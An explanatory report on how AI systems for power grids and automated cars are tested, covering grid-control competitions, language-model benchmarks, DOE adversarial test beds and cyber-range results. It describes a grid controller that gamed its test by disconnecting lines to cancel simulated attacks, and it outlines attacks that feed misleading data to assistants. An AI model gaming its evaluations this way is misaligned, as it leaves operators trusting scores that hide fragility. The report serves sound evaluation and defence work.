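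An AI system that sent 240 MW down these lines would get a full score on a test that covered only the intact grid. To detect the danger, the tester has to calculate the effect of each possible failure or make lines fail during the test.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

In RTE's competition series, Learning to Run a Power Network, entrants submit an AI agent that operates a simulated grid, and the organizers make lines fail. Many agents learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). They can't do that on a physical grid, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains, so RTE built an open-source simulator called Grid2Op.

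*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition of the competition, held for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Each scenario covers a week in 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step, the agent sees the complete state of the network, including the flow on each line, the production and consumption at each point, and how long any line has been out of service. It can try an action in a simulation before taking it, but the simulation doesn't show which lines will fail unexpectedly.

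In 2020, the agent could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and could also adjust power plants. Later editions also let it limit renewable output and use batteries. Grid2Op makes agents wait before acting on the same equipment again and restricts how fast power plants can change their output, according to *RL2Grid* (2025). The scenario ends early if any customers lose power.

The score is based on a monetary cost, which includes the energy lost as heat, the price of the agent's actions and, after a blackout, the value of the electricity the grid should still have delivered that week. The organisers convert this cost to a scale on which an immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0 and completing the week scores 80. Agents can earn up to 20 more points by reducing costs further. In 2020, an agent's final score was its average over 24 test weeks.

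An average like this is fine for ranking entrants but would make a poor acceptance threshold. An agent that scores 80 in 23 weeks and causes an immediate blackout in the remaining week still averages 72.5, so the average doesn't show the failure a grid operator would want to know about first.

### How the simulator makes lines fail

The score in the first edition of the challenge, in 2019, added up a measure of each line's spare capacity, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). In the three-line example, that would reward the 20 MW of spare capacity on each line. In 2020, one of the two tracks introduced an "opponent", a program that disconnects heavily loaded lines at random times.

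The 2021 opponent attacked about once a day, choosing from ten lines and picking heavily loaded ones more often. It took out only one line at a time, for two to eight hours. All agents faced attacks at the same times, though not necessarily on the same lines.

Random attacks check the N-1 rule only by sampling. With ten possible targets and one attack a day, each line on the list fails about once every ten days on average. If an agent leaves the grid unprepared for the loss of one of these lines, it has a roughly even chance of getting through a week without that line being attacked. Over 24 weeks it would almost certainly fail at least once, but a weak point at a line that isn't on the list could go undetected throughout. A thorough test would also calculate the effect of each possible single outage at every step, while keeping the attacks to show how well the agent recovers from a failure.

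In 2020, the best agent on the track with the opponent scored 59.26. Its developers, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, had no background in power systems. The agent failed to finish nine of the 24 weeks, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high. On the other track, which varied the share of renewable energy, a simple program that tried about 200 pre-selected switching actions came second with 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu's agent.

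### Calling a human in time

The 2021 edition also tested whether an agent could warn a human operator before it failed. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) expected operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future, so they wanted agents to recognise when they needed help.

The organisers represented an operator's attention as a budget of at most three points, rather than involving actual operators. Each alarm took one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, so an agent that had used it up had to wait 16 hours to raise another alarm.

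An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and ideally 35 minutes before, to give the operator time to study the problem. The agent also had to identify which of three areas was in trouble, and lost a third of the points if it chose the wrong one. It scored 100 alarm points for completing a week, up to 100 for a blackout with a valid alarm, and −200 for a blackout without one. Alarms made up 30% of the total score.

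The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner raised a valid alarm in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four. In all three of the winner's misses, the alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, which was too late. Judging by the points they earned, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area. (The points fit a formula that squares the timing error, although the paper prints one that doesn't.)

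An experiment with simpler agents shows that alarm results are hard to interpret alone, because they depend partly on the agent. The researchers wrote a rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 when paired with a capable agent. Adding a check of what would happen if another line failed raised these figures to 21 and 13. The agent that did nothing failed in obvious ways, so its failures were easier to predict.

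An agent that completes the week gets all 100 alarm points however often it called for help, so only the budget limits false alarms. This is a weakness in the scoring because, in a real control room, someone who had answered a false alarm every day for a month would probably start ignoring alarms.

The 2023 edition moved closer to the N-1 rule by requiring agents to raise an alert when they might not be able to cope with a line failure in the next hour. The energy software company Artelys won with 64.96 points, compared with 64.11 for the runner-up, according to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). The runner-up was slightly better at running the grid and much better at using renewable energy, but scored 48.97 for its alerts, compared with 61.13 for Artelys.

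### A controller that avoided the failures

Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the 2026 edition, named after the AI4RealNet project, and completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. Their controller combines conventional optimisation with short simulations of each promising action. They found no detectable benefit from adding components that learn from data.

Some of the controller's success comes from a loophole. The 2026 opponent divides the grid into three regions and has a list of lines it can attack in each. If any line on a region's list is already out of service, the opponent cancels its attack there. The controller therefore disconnects one listed line in each region whenever the grid isn't too heavily loaded.

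In the three-line example, this would mean running on two lines. The safe limit would fall from 200 MW to 100 MW, since another failure would leave only one line. The grid is more fragile, but another failure rarely happens in the simulation. Over 764 practice weeks, the trick cut attacks from 2,378 to 62.

The researchers explain the trick and measure its effect. The controller completed 706 of the practice weeks with it and 679 without it, while an agent that did nothing completed 152. Most of the controller's success in the simulation therefore doesn't depend on the trick. But the final result of 189 weeks is weak evidence about how the controller handles sudden failures, because the trick meant it faced so few of them. Krame Kadurha and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose another line might take advantage of the missing lines.

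The organisers could fix this by letting the opponent choose another target. The harder problem is finding such loopholes when entrants don't disclose them. This one would have been visible in the number of attacks each agent faced, so a test report should include that number as well as the score.

### Language models on grid questions, calculations and searches

The agents in RTE's competition are built for one task, but a language model could answer an engineer's questions, do calculations or run studies with other software. Researchers test these abilities in different ways, and the results vary widely.

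The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, tests what AI models know about the electric power sector. Its benchmark has more than 2,100 questions and answers from 94 specialists, according to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*. Models answer multiple-choice questions from memory, then again with web search, and finally write short answers to a subset of the questions. EPRI runs each model three times and reports the median. It gives hard questions three times the weight of easy ones, so a model can't get a high score from easy questions alone.

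*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests AI agents' calculations on 41 types of task, such as working out the current in a short circuit or scheduling the generators on a small grid. A program recalculates the physics and rejects any answer that breaks a limit, however convincing the explanation. Software can also create new cases of each type that no model has seen.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to find the 20 worst combinations of two simultaneous failures on a simulated grid with 46 lines and transformers that could fail. There are 1,035 possible pairs, and the model can check only 80 of them in a simulator. A computer could easily check every pair on a grid this small, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the grid. With 186 lines, as in RTE's recent competitions, there are 17,205.

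| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI (2026), March | Multiple-choice questions | 83–86% for leading models |
| EPRI, March 2026 | Expert-level questions with open-ended answers | 46–71% for top models |
| Trashchenkov, June 2026 | One new calculation of each of the 41 types | GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable answer to all 41 |
| Mylonas and colleagues, June 2026 | Finding the 20 worst double failures with a simulator | GPT-5.5 found 30% on average |

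EPRI reports that accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. If each question has four options, lucky guesses explain only about five of those points, because a model that knows 79% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 84%. Recognising a correct answer is presumably also easier than producing one, and the questions EPRI chose for the open-ended phase may have been harder. Web search improved scores by only about 2–4%. E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* reports that GPT-5 came first in the December 2025 round. GPT-5 has since had several successors, so these percentages are probably out of date, though the gap between the two formats may last longer.

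In the last two rows, the same model did almost perfectly on one test and poorly on the other. A simple method that checks the pairs whose lines are carrying the most power found 52% of the worst double failures. GPT-5.5 had a tool that ranked pairs this way and a second ranking tool that was much worse. It had no way to determine beforehand which would work better, but it could have tried some pairs from each and compared the results. Its results also varied widely across the eight versions of the grid.

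Control room operators would be right to worry about that result, but GPT-5.5 could still be useful for such work, since the worst pair it found was on average 96% as severe as the true worst. The model also ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in Trashchenkov's test, whereas Mylonas and colleagues gave it only six tools. That difference may explain part of the gap, because in another of Trashchenkov's experiments the Chinese model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 out of 1 with one agent program and 0.44 with another.

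Mylonas and colleagues also define a "false-safe" rate, the share of dangerous cases that a model fails to report with evidence from the simulator. This is worth measuring because an operator who hears that the grid is safe has no reason to look further. But their test has 52 dangerous pairs and lets the model report only 20, so even a perfect model would have a false-safe rate of 62%. The rate can rank models, but the test would need to allow longer reports before anyone could use the rate as an acceptance threshold.

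None of the language models adjusted power plants to make the grid safer, although they had a tool for doing so. One smaller model, Command-R, found some of the dangerous pairs but usually did not submit its report. A written exam would not have revealed either failure.

Tests that calculate the expected answer can also get it wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, all three AI agents correctly identified the faulty section of a network, but the marking program rejected their answer because it had misplaced the fault by one position. The program's built-in check missed the error because it used the same code. When every agent fails a task in the same way, Trashchenkov now takes this as a reason to inspect the task.

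### What the simulators leave out

Real protection equipment is more complicated than its simulated version. In the 2026 competition, a line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if it carries more than twice its limit. On a real grid, protective relays react to local measurements within a fraction of a second, and a badly set relay can disconnect a healthy line. This turns one failure into two, which the N-1 rule doesn't cover. The simulation's five-minute steps are too long to show such a sequence.

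Grid2Op also gives agents accurate measurements of the whole network. In the three-line example, suppose one meter reads 40 MW when its line is carrying 80 MW. The total appears to be 200 MW, the safe limit, when it is really 240 MW. An experienced operator might notice the error because three identical lines should carry the same amount. A fair test of an AI system would include false readings, whether from a broken meter or an attacker, to see if the system notices them too.

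The attention budget is a crude substitute for a human operator. It recovers at the same rate on a quiet Sunday as during a storm, when operators may be dealing with dozens of other alarms and several phone calls. It also assumes that an operator who gets 35 minutes' warning will know what to do, which only a test with people could check.

Severe weather is perhaps the most serious omission. A storm can bring down several lines in one area within minutes and stop wind turbines at the same time, but the competition's opponent disconnects at most one line per region. RL2Grid describes Grid2Op's demand and generation data as representing "ideal conditions". Adding more simulated storms would help only if the designers knew which equipment tends to fail together, and they have few past examples to learn from.

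Several centres often share control of a real grid, whereas most agents control the whole simulated network. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for several agents that share control.

The 2023 competition tested whether agents could cope with a change of simulator. Artelys' agent scored 66.24 on the original simulator and 61.74 on a more realistic one, which rose to 63.29 after some retraining. The small drop is encouraging, but the second simulator presumably leaves out many of the same things as the first.

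### Shadow trials

In a shadow trial, an AI system receives live data from the control room and recommends actions but can't carry them out. This exposes it to the grid's real meters, weather and equipment without putting anyone's supply at risk.

A sensible trial would first hide the AI's recommendations from the utility's operators and show them later. While the recommendations are hidden, the operators decide independently, so the utility can fairly compare their decisions with the AI's. Once the operators can see the recommendations, the utility can learn whether they find the advice useful and notice when it's wrong, but an operator who agrees with the AI may simply be following it.

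If the AI recommends opening line 42 and the operator opens line 12 instead, nobody sees what opening line 42 would have done. To score the recommendation, the utility has to recreate that moment in a simulator and check both actions against the N-1 rule. It can't just count how often the AI agrees with the operator, because the operator may have missed a better option. The trial therefore still depends on a simulator, although the simulation starts from conditions that really occurred.

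Dangerous moments are also rare. Suppose a grid has 30 unexpected line failures in a year, and the AI recommends a safe response to every one. A system that gives unsafe advice in 10% of such cases would still have about a 4% chance of a perfect record (0.9³⁰). The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate of unsafe advice is below 10%, but not that it is below 1%. Showing that would take safe responses to about 300 failures in a row, or ten years of them. The utility will therefore need simulated failures as well, and could use the trial to check that the simulator's predictions match what happens on the grid.

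Few results from shadow trials in control rooms appear to have been published. EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* says the next phase of its benchmarking will be pilots at utilities, where AI assistants will be used in operational work and assessed for accuracy, trust and their effect on operations. An earlier paper, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), demonstrated a system that offered users several possible remedies for overloaded lines, but on a simulated grid.

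### What grid operators use now

Grid operators already use AI for work that doesn't involve controlling equipment. In *AI systems in the energy sector*, Heymann, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that European transmission operators use to predict demand, and a language-model tool that helps with requests to connect new renewable power plants. They also describe an AI system that reconfigures the grid by itself, which they call futuristic.

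Heymann and colleagues compared six systems on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system uses live data and whether a failure could cause widespread harm. The autonomous grid controller ranked as the riskiest, with six "yes" answers. The comparison covers the systems' features and does not measure how often they fail, so a well-tested controller would get the same result as an untested one. The researchers expect assistants that advise operators to arrive much sooner than full autonomy.

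Some of these assistants are in development. Artelys is working with the grid operator TenneT on a tool that plans switching for the following day, which leaves staff time to check its suggestions. EPRI has built aLLarMa, an application that lets users ask a language model about alarms and other operational data. EPRI's April 2026 slides present the application as a concept, under the question of whether AI can be used safely with such data.

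EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with tasks such as drafting and summarising, where mistakes are easy to spot and do little damage. Mistakes in switching lines during a storm are hard to spot and can do a lot of damage.

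## Security test beds for AI in the energy sector

The opponent in RTE's competitions disconnects power lines but never feeds the AI agent false information. A real attacker might, because misleading a control-room assistant could be easier than damaging a line. In 2026, the US Department of Energy announced two platforms for testing AI against attackers, Mjölnir in April and Stormbreaker in July. Both test AI systems rather than the energy sector's ability to withstand an attack. The department's cybersecurity office, CESER, developed them with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre in California.

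### Attacking an uploaded model

The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Mjölnir as a platform where users upload a model and run adversarial tests, which imitate attempts to manipulate the model or extract private information from it. The platform takes models that support energy operations, planning and grid management, presumably including a utility's demand forecaster. The tests estimate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, or to expose sensitive or proprietary data. They also examine how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in.

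The department hasn't listed the attacks. In general, an attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from or the data it reads in use. If a forecasting model reads falsely high temperatures on a freezing evening, it may predict too little demand and leave the operator short of power. A tester would want to know how far the forecast moved and whether the grid's reserves would have covered the gap.

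Grid data often contain sensitive information that could put the public at risk if leaked, according to *Testing Fine Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis* (2026), which favours running language models on local, offline computers. This keeps the data away from outside AI companies, but a model trained on confidential records might still reveal them to anyone who can ask it questions. A utility could measure this by adding 200 invented records to the training data and counting how many testers can recover. If they recover six, the leakage rate is 3%. The department doesn't say whether Mjölnir measures leaks this way.

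The platform is also meant to show which of several models is most robust "and by what margin". That margin can be calculated in more than one way. In an invented example, forecaster A's average error rises from 2% on normal data to 3% under attack, while B's rises from 1.5% to 9%. A's margin is 6 percentage points if the tester compares the errors under attack, but 6.5 points if the tester compares how much each error grew. B is still more accurate on normal data, which a utility would miss if it looked only at the security ranking.

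The comparison also depends on the choice of attacks. If the testers developed their attacks on models like A, then B may look robust only because nobody has searched for its weaknesses. A low success rate shows that those attacks mostly failed, and a more inventive attacker might do better.

A utility or vendor can upload a model to a test bed if it built the model or downloaded an open one and trained it further. The leading commercial language models run on their developers' servers, and customers can't copy their weights, so a utility that uses one would need a test bed that can connect to it.

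### Changing one part of the configuration

Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir to language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology. It could test systems like Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, in which AI agents coordinate the separate simulations that grid engineers use for reliability checks, scheduling and planning for equipment failures.

An AI agent's behavior depends on at least six components, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026): the underlying model, its system instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the environment. Conventional benchmarks change only the model. Stormbreaker's "configuration transfer" lets users change one or more of the other components in a controlled experiment and measure the effect.

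Changing the agent program around a model can have a large effect, as Trashchenkov found when he ran the same model in two different programs. For security, the model's tools may be the most important component to vary. A tester could give an assistant the same misleading maintenance note twice, once when it can only read measurements and once when it can also send commands. The note might mislead the assistant both times, but the assistant could disconnect a customer only when it can send commands.

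Changing one component at a time makes the cause of any difference clear, but it can miss how components interact. Suppose an assistant spots 60% of false meter readings. Clearer instructions raise this to 70% on their own, and so does a tool that checks readings against each other. Together they might raise it to 95% if the new instructions explain when to use the tool, or to only 65% if they discourage extra steps. The tester has to try both changes together to measure their combined effect.

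Testing every combination of three options for each of the six components would require 3⁶, or 729, configurations. Changing one component at a time from a single starting configuration requires only 13 (the original plus two alternatives for each component). At 20 runs per configuration, that is 260 runs instead of 14,580. A sensible approach is to test these 13 first, then try combinations of the changes that mattered most.

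### Making a scenario harder until the model fails

Stormbreaker's other method, "limit discovery", makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. The department gives no worked example, so the following one is hypothetical.

A utility wants an assistant to read repair crews' notes at the end of a shift and list the power lines that are back in service. The tester starts with 10 notes and doubles the number each time. The assistant gets the whole list right with 10, 20, 40 and 80 notes but leaves out a line with 160. She then tries 120 notes, and it fails, and 100, and it succeeds. The limit seems to be between 100 and 120 notes.

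Each level needs more than one attempt, because a language model may give different answers to the same request. An assistant that handles 100 notes correctly 70% of the time will probably pass a single attempt, but it has less than a 3% chance of passing ten in a row. Even ten passes leave some doubt, since an assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten. The tester therefore has to decide how reliable the assistant must be before she can say where its limit is.

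The result is more useful to the utility than an average score. If a quiet shift produces 30 notes and a storm produces 150, the utility could use the assistant on quiet days and leave storms to its staff. But this limit applies only to the number of notes. The assistant might fail with only 15 notes if two of them contradict each other, and the tester will discover that only if she thinks to test contradictory notes.

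Tests with a fixed maximum difficulty can become uninformative as models improve. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, describes a set of cybersecurity tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert about 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a tight cap on how much text it could process, so the tasks were too short to show where its reliability would start to fall. Limit discovery avoids this problem as long as testers can keep producing harder scenarios, which is easy with repair notes but much more work with a simulated network.

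### Users, access and results

The Department of Energy describes the intended users of both platforms but doesn't name any actual users. Mjölnir is for utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, AI suppliers, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". The department doesn't explain how an organisation qualifies, what a test costs or who can see an uploaded model. Those details matter to a utility whose model was trained on confidential data. For Stormbreaker, the department provides an email address for organisations that want to see a demonstration or collaborate.

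The designs of both platforms are public, but as of December 2026 the department doesn't appear to have published any test results. There is therefore no evidence yet that either platform finds weaknesses that a utility's own tests would miss. Neither announcement mentions an acceptance threshold, and Stormbreaker is explicitly meant to avoid relying on "a single static threshold", so a utility would have to set its own.

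The department may have good reasons for secrecy, since a report that a particular utility's assistant accepts false maintenance notes would help an attacker. But it could publish results such as how much robustness varied, or how often changing a model's tools made it less safe, without naming the models or explaining the attacks. Other utilities would then have some idea of what to check. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, CESER has also funded four projects on AI and energy security at another federal laboratory, and their goals include evaluation tools.

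### When AI is the attacker

The department says Stormbreaker can also show how well an AI system could help an attacker, which is a separate question from whether an attacker could fool a utility's own AI. A model's failure to carry out an intrusion is mildly reassuring, whereas an assistant's failure to detect one is bad for the utility.

The AI Security Institute has published results from testing AI attackers on "cyber ranges", simulated networks it builds for a model to try to break into without human help. The hardest range, Zero Energy, doesn't represent an energy operator, despite its name. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls it an "enterprise network", and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

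An older range called Cooling Tower is closer to the energy sector. The Decoder explains that it involves operational technology of the kind found in power plants and factories. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial controls, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

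In any test with several stages, the overall success rate can hide where a model fails. Suppose one model gets through the IT stage 10% of the time and, when it does, completes the industrial stage 90% of the time. For another model, the rates are reversed. Both complete the whole range in 9% of attempts, but a utility should worry much more about the first model if an attacker already has access to the utility's control systems. Starting some attempts at the industrial stage would reveal the difference.

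A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An earlier version of the same model had failed, which shows how quickly a reassuring result can become out of date. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in cyber capability since April, so current models would probably do better on Cooling Tower.

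Even so, the result doesn't mean that AI could black out a town. The institute gave the model initial access to a small, undefended network and didn't penalise it for actions that would have set off alarms. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and prevent a second one. The test measures what an attacker's AI can do under these easy conditions, so it can't show whether a power company's defences would withstand the attack. The Bank of England's planned AI scenario addresses that kind of question for financial firms.

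### Security and everyday operation

An AI system can be very hard to manipulate and still be bad at its job. A program that always recommends doing nothing can't be tricked into opening a power line, so it would do perfectly on that part of a security test. But in simulations by Krame Kadurha and colleagues, an agent that did nothing failed in most weeks.

A model can also pass everyday tests and still be vulnerable to attack, because attackers look for errors that would otherwise occur only by chance. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in response to one combination of readings that would normally occur once in 50 years. An everyday test would almost certainly miss this flaw, and it might not matter much in ordinary use. But an attacker who discovered the combination could produce it on the coldest night of the winter.

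To compare the harm from ordinary errors with the harm from attacks, a utility needs to know how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. Suppose its AI assistant makes one recommendation a day, and an attacker targets it on one day in 1,000, getting it to give dangerous advice 20% of the time. On other days it gives dangerous advice 0.5% of the time. Over 1,000 days, the utility should expect about five dangerous recommendations from ordinary errors and 0.2 from attacks. If each does similar damage, improving everyday performance looks far more urgent. But if an attacker's timing makes each failure under attack 100 times as damaging, attacks account for four times as much expected harm as ordinary errors. A security test bed can estimate the 20% success rate, but not how often attackers will try.

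Security tests provide some evidence about ordinary faults, because a model that notices an attacker's false readings may also notice a broken meter. Mjölnir's tests of performance during failures may therefore be useful to a utility that isn't especially worried about hackers. The evidence is limited, though, because an attacker would try to make false readings look plausible, while a broken meter might show zero.

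Making a model more secure can make it less safe. If a security test shows that false readings can mislead a utility's assistant, the utility might train it to discount unusual readings. During a severe storm, many genuine readings are unusual, and the assistant might then classify a real overload as an attack. The utility should therefore repeat its everyday tests, including those that cover storms, after every security change.

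## Scenario tests for approving automated cars, with aviation as a contrast

Utilities that use the US Department of Energy's test beds set their own acceptance thresholds. Carmakers in Europe have less freedom, because an authority must approve each type of vehicle before they can sell it. For self-driving cars, the authority relies partly on scenario tests, which examine the AI system that drives the car and the sensors and brakes it depends on.

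### From a sentence to a test run

Engineers describe a driving scenario at three levels of detail. The first, a functional scenario, is a description in words, such as "a slower vehicle moves into the car's lane on a motorway". It contains no speeds or distances, so engineers can't run it as a test.

A logical scenario adds a range for each quantity that matters. In this one, known as a cut-in, the car might travel at 20 to 36 metres per second (m/s), the other vehicle might be up to 15 m/s slower, and the gap between them might be 5 to 60 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value for a single run. For example, the car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the other vehicle at 20 m/s, and the gap is 25 metres.

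The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly. Five quantities with ten values each give 100,000 possible runs, far more than a team could carry out on a test track. Somebody also has to decide where each range ends. If the smallest gap in the logical scenario is 15 metres, the tests will not show what the car does at 12 metres.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to support these choices with evidence, which can come from recorded drives, crash records or studies of how people drive. For dangerous situations, the ranges should also extend beyond values already in databases.

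### Where the scenarios come from

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which the maker intends the system to work. It sets the outer limits of the scenario tests. The maker defines the domain, so a company whose cameras work poorly in heavy rain can leave heavy rain out.

The company can't ignore rain, though. Under the EU rules, the car has to detect when it reaches the edge of its domain and then carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means stopping in the safest place possible. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². From 30 m/s, stopping at that rate takes 7.5 seconds and more than 110 metres, in weather the system wasn't designed for. A careful tester would therefore include a scenario in which heavy rain starts partway through a journey.

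The EU rules divide scenarios inside the domain into ordinary traffic, critical situations and failures of the vehicle's equipment. Manufacturers can derive all three kinds from data or expert analysis. Traffic recordings show what usually happens and how often, such as how many drivers cut in with less than 15 metres to spare. Crash records add events too rare to appear in a few months of recordings.

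Both sources mostly describe human driving, and an automated car can fail in ways that people don't. Engineers wouldn't learn from a crash database to test what happens when a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture of an empty road. Expert analysis is better for finding such cases. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start with a bad outcome, such as hitting a parked lorry, and work backwards through its possible causes. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they take one component at a time, ask how it could fail and work forwards to the effects. They could find the frozen camera with either method, but only if somebody thinks of freezing as a way for a camera to fail.

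### A cut-in, worked through

In the concrete scenario, the car is 10 m/s faster than the vehicle that moves in ahead of it, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. Suppose a careful driver takes 0.75 seconds to react. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, uses the same figure in its model of such a driver. During that time the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres. The driver then brakes at 6 m/s², and the gap shrinks by another 8.3 metres before the two speeds match. The general formula is

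gap needed = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

where *v* is the closing speed, *t* is the reaction time and *b* is the braking rate. Here the answer is 15.8 metres.

If the vehicle cuts in 25 metres ahead, the driver avoids it with about 9 metres to spare. At 12 metres, a collision is unavoidable. The driver has 4.5 metres left when the brakes come on, and hits the vehicle while travelling about 24 km/h faster.

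Repeating the calculation for every closing speed gives an acceptance threshold, a line between the collisions a careful driver would avoid and those that no careful driver could. An automated car has to avoid every collision on the avoidable side. Any contact in the 25-metre run is a failure, even if the car has passed 99 other runs. A collision in the 12-metre run isn't automatically a failure, but the car should still brake hard to reduce the impact. Judging each run separately avoids the weakness of the average scores in RTE's grid competitions, where 23 good weeks could hide a blackout.

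The line also depends on other details of the scenario. If the vehicle brakes gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it has moved in, the careful driver needs 24.6 metres, so a gap of 25 metres leaves only 40 centimetres. The EU's track tests therefore include vehicles that cut in while accelerating, braking or holding a constant speed.

### The EU's version of the line

The EU rules put a machine in place of the driver. They express the limit as a time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The car must avoid a collision if this time is longer than

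*v*/(2*b*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

when the other vehicle has moved more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The car gets 0.1 seconds (*ρ*) to start braking and 0.3 seconds (*τ*) to reach its full braking rate of 6 m/s². Only half of *τ* counts, because the brakes are already slowing the car while their force builds up. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.08 seconds, or 10.8 metres.

If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, the rules assume that the vehicle brakes at only 2.4 m/s² in a cut-in and reaches that rate in 0.12 seconds. The table shows the gap above which each driver or vehicle should avoid a collision.

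| Closing speed | Careful driver in the example | EU rule, belted passengers | EU rule, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.8 m | 3.3 m | 6.0 m |
| 10 m/s | 15.8 m | 10.8 m | 22.4 m |
| 15 m/s | 30.0 m | 22.5 m | 49.3 m |

An automated car with belted passengers therefore has to avoid the collision at 12 metres, which the careful driver couldn't avoid. A self-driving bus with standing passengers, however, could hit a vehicle that cut in 20 metres ahead and still comply, because harder braking could throw the passengers to the floor.

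The comparison with the careful driver is also less favourable to the machine than it seems. The EU limit applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. An attentive person who used that time to react would be almost ready to brake when timing began, and would need less than 9 metres. A comparison of people and machines means very little unless the tester starts timing both at the same moment.

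A maker can also depart from the limit by using different parameters if it documents them, shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and supports its assumptions with data from vehicles in use.

### How good a driver is careful enough?

The new UN rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But it needs interpretation before anyone can test a car against it.

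GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes draft UN guidance on the subject. Under the draft, makers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, including any national differences, and may use more than one approach. According to the same summary, a British proposal of May 2026 named two approaches. One compares the car with a reference driver, as in the cut-in calculation. The other assesses the car's behaviour, presumably by setting out what a careful driver would do and checking that the car does it.

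The reference driver gives a clear line between pass and fail, but the calculation starts late. A good driver might notice that a vehicle in the next lane is catching up with a slow lorry, guess that it will pull out, and slow down before it does. The 12-metre gap might then never occur. The EU rules require "anticipatory behaviour" but set no numerical threshold for it, so a behavioural assessment has to cover it. However, two assessors may disagree about whether a car slowed down enough beside a row of parked vans. The draft guidance doesn't treat either approach as better, so makers can choose the one that suits their car.

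The EU rules use a slightly different comparison, defining an unreasonable risk as one higher than the risk from manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. The European Commission suggests an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for introducing automated vehicles to the market, though manufacturers can justify another measure.

Nobody can verify such a limit by road testing before approval. Even with no deaths, a maker would need about 30 million hours of driving to be 95% confident of meeting it. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years, and by then the software would have changed many times. Scenario tests are faster because they skip the uneventful hours.

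The maker also has to show that the car is no riskier than manual driving in any safety-relevant scenario. Otherwise, a car that prevented many rear-end collisions could have a good overall record while hitting more cyclists than human drivers do.

### Simulators, test tracks and public roads

Engineers can simulate thousands of cut-ins overnight and pick out those in which the car only just avoids a collision. They can then repeat some of these on a test track, with a soft dummy vehicle on a moving platform. They can't stage a dangerous cut-in on a public road, but road tests show how the car copes with roundabouts, roadworks and a police officer's hand signals.

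For EU approval, the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests that fit the car's operational design domain, so simulation alone is not enough. These include a test for excessive caution, in which the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. Without this test, a car that braked hard for shadows could do very well in collision-avoidance tests but cause vehicles behind to run into it.

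Engineers can also use the track to check the simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts the car will have 14 metres left after the 25-metre cut-in, but on the track it has only 11. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the missing 3 metres correspond to a delay of 0.3 seconds. Perhaps the real radar takes longer than the simulated one to detect the vehicle. Engineers can add the delay to the simulator and check it with new runs, ideally at other speeds.

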